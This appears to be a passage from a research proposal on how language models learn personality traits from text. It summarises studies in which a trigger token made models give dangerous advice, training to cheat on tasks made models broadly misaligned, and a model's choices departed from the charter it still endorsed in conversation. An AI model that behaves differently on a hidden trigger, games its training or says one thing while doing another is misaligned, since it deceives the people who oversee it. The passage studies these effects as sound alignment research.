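*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply rules they have read about but not practised. The models assigned ships to trade routes in a fictional world with a seven-rule charter. They were first trained on documents covering all seven rules, then fine-tuned on examples that required only five.

For the other two rules, the documents raised the share of choices that followed the charter from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, but only from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone following them. The tolvic experiment should therefore compare stories about tolvic people with documents that only describe them.

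O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) have come closest so far to inventing a trait, in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They added a new token to a model's vocabulary and trained the model on about 300 million tokens of text about AI systems that behave badly when the token is present and well when it is absent. After further training, adding the token to the prompt sharply raised the model's Dark Triad scores on TRAIT, the test built from everyday situations. The text about these AI systems had described harmful advice and rogue behaviour, not personality questionnaires.

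However, the further training also included examples of dangerous advice, all marked with the token. Control models had learned from their documents that the token made AI systems talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or that it had no effect. After the same advice training, the token made these models misbehave about as much as the other models. Most of the effect on behaviour may therefore have come from the examples rather than the documents. In the tolvic experiment, the word "tolvic" should never appear in fine-tuning examples.

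The choice of word for the token matters too. O'Brien and colleagues' token contained the word "quarantine", and telling the finished model it was in "quarantine mode", without the token, raised its rate of dangerous advice from 21% to 51%. A token that resembles no English word would reduce this effect.

If a model reproduced the actions in its documents but showed no change in actions they didn't describe, that would count against the association explanation, especially if the model was large and had been given many varied documents. The main confound is that the model may translate "tolvic" into "cautious" and use associations it has already learned about cautious people. The experiment would still separate knowledge of actions from knowledge of questionnaire items, but it wouldn't show how a model learns a trait without relying on one it has already learned. Adding an arbitrary habit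 to the documents, such as always choosing the blue folder, would test whether the model also learns links that don't follow from "cautious".

This would take a moderate amount of compute. At O'Brien and colleagues' average of about 590 tokens per document, 10,000 documents would contain about six million tokens. Their runs used a 120-billion-parameter model and 100 times as much text, and each took about 690 processor-hours.

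### Reversing what a trait means for behaviour

The tolvic experiment can show that models can learn associations from text, but not that they learned the real ones this way. To test that, researchers could change the text about a real trait. They would train one model on stories and articles in which neurotic people worry as much as ever but invest boldly, and a second model on the same documents with cautious investments instead. They would then compare how the two models' neurotic personas handle money, act in other risky situations and answer the BFI.

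It helps to know how strong a link is before trying to reverse it. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened 24 traits one at a time in three models and measured how much the other traits changed. After fine-tuning on 50 examples per trait, known correlations between human traits predicted these changes with a rank correlation of only 0.32. The changes in the other two models predicted them much better, with a rank correlation of 0.71. The models therefore share a pattern of associations that only partly matches the human one. For example, training for cooperation made models less agreeable, the opposite of what we would expect from human psychology.

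Hunter and colleagues also found that some effects of fine-tuning appeared regardless of which trait they targeted, so the second model, with the usual direction, is essential.

Existing links are hard to override. Jose and Stastny tried to do so by training a model on about 56,000 documents that described cheating on training tasks as acceptable and useful to developers. When asked, the model described such cheating favourably, and it defended that view in debate. But when they trained it to cheat, it became broadly misaligned. Its misalignment scores in the four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without training on the documents.

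They suggest that about 200 million tokens were too few to counteract the effect of pretraining. Comparing that number with all of pretraining overstates the difficulty, since very little pretraining text is about AI systems cheating. Neuroticism may be harder to change, because novels, diaries and advice columns often describe anxious people.

A few examples of behaviour can outweigh many documents. In Baines and colleagues' fictional world, a model that had read 190 million tokens about the charter followed it in 90% of choices when the fine-tuning examples were consistent with both following the charter and pursuing profit. When the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with choices that put profit first, the model followed the charter in 13% of choices, but still endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. An experiment on reversed associations must therefore measure choices,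 because the model may describe neurotic people differently but still play them the same way.

It would count against the association explanation if the model wrote new stories about bold neurotic investors without a reminder in the prompt, but its neurotic personas invested exactly as before, however much it was trained. That would suggest that the links it learned from text don't guide its choices. A failure to reverse the behaviour would not by itself count against the explanation, since the old association may just be strong.

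The main confound is that the model might change its definition of "neurotic", or treat the documents as describing a separate fictional world. Researchers could check by asking for a definition and by testing behaviours that the documents left alone. They would also have to repeat the tests after any further training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason at length. Each amount of text needs its own training runs in both directions, so testing five amounts with four runs per direction would take 40 runs.

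### Raising a model without the questionnaires

All these experiments start with a model already pretrained on a very wide range of text. The most direct test of what pretraining contributes is to pretrain a model with some of that text left out.

Linguists already do this with small models. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes filtered corpus training, in which researchers remove every sentence with a certain structure, train one model on what remains and another on the full text, and compare them. For example, they remove sentences whose subject has an added phrase, as in "the keys to the cabinet are lost", and test whether the model trained on the remaining text still makes the verb agree with "keys". That model could learn this from simpler sentences and from similar phrases elsewhere. According to *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language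 Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026), most work of this kind has shown how models handle uses they have seen little or no direct evidence for.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a character's behaviour. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, told each one it was an AI assistant, and offered it a choice between a well-behaved and a misaligned action. Models trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text lowered this to 31%.

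Adding text worked better than removing it. When about 1% of the training text was stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems, the rate fell to 9%. On questions about situations that these documents had not covered, it fell from 40% to 6%. So text about how a kind of character acts can change what a model does when it plays that character, including in new situations. This is close to the association explanation of traits, although "AI assistant" is a role rather than a trait, and the questions offered only two answers.

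A version for personality would need at least four sets of training text: the full set, one without inventories and scoring keys, one without passages that link traits to actions, and one with an equal amount of unrelated text removed. If removing the inventories made the personas' behaviour stop fitting their traits, but removing the passages that link traits to actions did not, that would be strong evidence against the association explanation.

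The filter is the main confound. Questionnaire items are easy to find, but a novel can show an anxious man selling his shares without ever calling him anxious. A filter strict enough to catch this would remove much of the text the model needs to learn what "anxious" means. A more practical experiment would borrow the linguists' approach and remove only passages in which anxious people deal with money, keeping those about their travel, friendships and work. If a neurotic persona still chose the bond, the model would have extended the trait to financial decisions without having seen examples of it there.

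The models must also be large enough to show persona effects. Zhou and colleagues found these effects in base models with 7 to 9 billion weights, so models the size of Tice and colleagues' should be about the smallest that would work. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took around 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor. Four sets of text with three runs each would take around 240,000 hours, by far the most computing time of any of the experiments. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of adding documents by adding them only in the last tenth of training, but removing text that late would achieve little, because the model would already have learned from it.

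### Undoing what survey training changed

Nobody yet knows whether one internal change lay behind both the new questionnaire answers and the new moral choices of Lulla and colleagues' models.

Researchers could train an open model on answers that indicate high neuroticism, with no persona and no system prompt about personality. They would then give the original and trained models the same neutral questions and take the difference between their average activations as the direction of the change. Next, they would erase this direction from the trained model's activations at every layer while it answers a new questionnaire and, in a separate conversation, makes investments. Kocielnik and colleagues used the same kind of erasure in their steering study of risk-taking.

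The share of the change in behaviour that depends on the direction is

(rate after training − rate after erasing) / (rate after training − original rate).

Suppose the original model chooses the bond 50% of the time, the trained model 70%, and the trained model with the direction erased 54%. Erasing the direction then removes 16 of the 20 percentage points that training added, or 80%. If erasing a random direction lowers the rate only to 68%, it removes 10% of the increase, so the effect is specific to this direction. If a shared disposition underlies both the choices and the questionnaire answers, erasing the direction should also return the answers to normal. Adding the direction to the original model would show whether the direction alone can produce the change.

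If erasing the direction restored the questionnaire answers but left the investments changed, that would count only against a shared disposition. It would count against the association explanation if, before any erasing, a model gave neurotic answers to entirely new items but invested just like a control model trained on strong opinions about tea.

The main confound is that when researchers erase a direction, the model may produce the behaviour in another way. The behaviour could therefore survive even if the internal change matters in the intact model. Erasing can also damage the model or remove a general habit of giving extreme answers, so they would need to test the model's other abilities and, for comparison, erase the direction produced by the tea training. They should also build the direction from several training runs and treat each run as one case, much as Kocielnik and colleagues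 grouped their results by steering vector when estimating uncertainty.

The experiment would need only a few dozen training answers and a mid-sized open model. OpenAI did something similar with models trained on bad advice in its work on the "toxic persona" direction, but nobody appears to have done it with a model trained only on a personality questionnaire.
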